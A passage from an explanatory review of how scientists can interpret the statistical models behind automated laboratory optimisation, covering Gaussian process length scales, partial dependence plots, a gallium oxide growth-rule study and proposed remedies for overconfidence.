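Biswas and colleagues say the method reduces human voting by at least 75%. But the reviewer still has to look at all the votes to find the wrong ones, so the method probably saves less attention than that. The tests used simulated images and recorded measurements, not a live experiment. The researchers judged the final curves to be better than those with the largest measured area, but they applied the same preferences that had guided the search, so an independent expert's opinion would be more convincing.

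### What a fitted model can show about causes

In a campaign, unlike in an observational study, the laboratory sets the temperature itself. If yield falls when only the temperature rises, and repeats agree, temperature is a cause. But the algorithm usually changes several settings at once, so the chemist relies on a model to separate their effects. Even a correct estimate of temperature's effect doesn't explain the chemistry behind it.

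Fitted length scales are the easiest part of a Gaussian process to read. An input that has no effect should get a very long one. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) gives an example with 120 simulated results and two inputs, only one of which mattered. The fitted length scales were about 1.7 for the input that mattered and 140 for the other.

Ranking the settings that do have an effect is much riskier. *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes* (Piironen and Vehtari, 2015) points out that a short length scale may reflect a curved response rather than a large one. Suppose yield rises steadily by 30 points across the temperature range, but rises and falls by 2 points several times across the range of stirring speeds. The model could give stirring speed the shorter length scale, although temperature affects yield far more.

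The fitted length scales can also be unstable. Cai notes that two fits with almost the same predictions can have different length scales, and that the result may depend on where the fitting software starts. The ranking of the settings is often more reliable than the values. A useful check is to add a fake setting, such as a random number for each run. It can't affect the yield, so its fitted relevance shows how important an irrelevant setting can appear by chance.

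In *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive*, Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017) rank variables by the model's predictions near the existing data instead of by length scales. This selected variables better, and the results varied less. In a campaign, however, most of the data may be near the best recipe, so the ranking would mainly describe that area.

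A partial dependence plot shows how the predicted result changes with one setting, averaged over the others. To calculate the plotted value at 110 °C in the yield campaign, the software keeps the time and catalyst amount from each of the 60 runs, replaces the temperature with 110 °C, and averages the 60 predicted yields. The laboratory may never have tested most of those combinations.

Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues studied this problem in searches for good neural-network settings in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots* (2021). In one case, a partial dependence plot showed the error rising with the maximum number of units in the network, when it actually fell. Bayesian optimisation had sampled some regions heavily and others hardly at all, but the plot gave predictions from both equal weight.

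The first remedy is to draw a confidence band around the curve. The second is to divide the search space into regions according to how uncertain the model is, and plot each one separately. On 35 tuning tasks, this narrowed the band in the region containing the best settings by 31–52% on average, depending on the setting, and the curves matched the truth more closely. But in some tests on a mathematical function with heavily clustered samples, the regional plots matched slightly less well, so a narrower band doesn't always mean a more accurate plot.

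Variable importance gives each setting a single score. In a random forest, the score is usually the share of the reduction in prediction error that comes from splitting the data on that setting. It doesn't show the direction of an effect, such as whether more catalyst helps or hurts. It can also be low for a setting that matters if the algorithm chose one value early and rarely changed it.

### A growth rule that a person could follow

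In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026) went further and tested an interpretation in the laboratory. They grew gallium oxide films by sputtering, which knocks atoms from a solid target onto a heated wafer. The campaign varied temperature, power, argon flow and oxygen flow over 66 runs to minimize the Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the film. The best film measured 182 millielectronvolts (meV), and a repeat measured 184 meV.

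The researchers then fitted a random forest to the results. It accounted for 92% of the variation in the runs used to fit it, but only about 43% in runs left out. The plots suggested that each setting had its own best range, largely independent of the others. The main exception was temperature and oxygen, where adding their separate effects left 12% of the variation in their joint effect unexplained.

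This gave a simple rule of tuning the four settings one at a time, then adjusting temperature and oxygen together. A person following it without an optimiser reached 183 meV after 58 runs of tuning one setting at a time, matched the original record at run 65 and reached 163 meV at run 85.

The result shows that the rule works, but not how much it helped, because the person had about 20 more runs than the original campaign and nobody searched by hand without the rule. Kanarik and colleagues' engineers mostly changed one or two settings at a time anyway. Without the rule, a person might not have guessed which two settings to adjust together, and adjusting them in the final stage produced the record.

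The team also added 63 runs spread through the gaps in the search space, which, with the runs done by hand, brought the dataset to 215. The forest now accounted for 65% of the variation in runs left out of the fit. For temperature and oxygen, the part of their joint effect that their separate effects couldn't explain rose from 12% to 29%. The original campaign had identified the right pair but underestimated their interaction by more than half.

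Wakabayashi and colleagues say their analysis isn't meant to establish a complete microscopic mechanism, but they tested whether the findings applied beyond the original aluminium oxide wafers. On gallium oxide wafers, two recipes with low Urbach energies also gave high-quality crystals, while one with a high Urbach energy gave a worse crystal. Three recipes are a small test, but they are better evidence of a general trend than another plot of the original 66 runs.

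### Which remedies have been tested

The gallium oxide study provides the best evidence for adding runs away from the optimum. But this took 63 gap-filling runs, almost as many as in the original campaign. A smaller set might have given much of the benefit, but the researchers didn't report its results separately in their main analysis.

Showing people the model's uncertainty takes fewer resources. *CIME4R*, which describes a tool for exploring reaction campaigns, reports a trial in which chemists chose the next five experiments after seeing a map of predicted yields and uncertainties. Three ligands (molecules that bind to the metal in a catalyst) had very uncertain predictions because nobody had tested them, and every chemist chose at least one. This suggests that chemists will test unexplored options when they can see the uncertainty. A comparison with chemists who saw only the predicted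 yields would show how much seeing the uncertainties affected the choices.

In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people became less confident in their understanding of a mechanism after being asked to explain it in detail. This exercise takes very little time. Before the yield campaign's final checks, the chemist could write down why 95 °C works best and what yield to expect in another solvent. Lower confidence helps only if the chemist was overconfident, so the laboratory would still need to test the prediction.

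Messeri and Crockett recommend teams with varied backgrounds and ways of thinking. They cite evidence that such teams solve problems better and that interdisciplinary teams do more trustworthy AI research in biology and medicine. They don't settle whether expertise protects scientists from illusions of understanding, or which interventions do.

Li's proposal to pair each claim with a stronger one that the evidence doesn't support is also untested. Li calls the gradual move from the weaker claim to the stronger one "claim drift". To correct it, scientists can collect more evidence or, without more laboratory work, weaken the claim, narrow the conditions it covers or change how certain it sounds.

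A laboratory could test these remedies on people. It could give two groups of chemists the same 60 results and best recipe, but show only one group the uncertainty map and the list of excluded conditions. Both groups would then predict the yields of ten new recipes, some close to the best one and some far from it, and give a range for each prediction. Running the ten recipes would show which group predicted better and whether either was overconfident.
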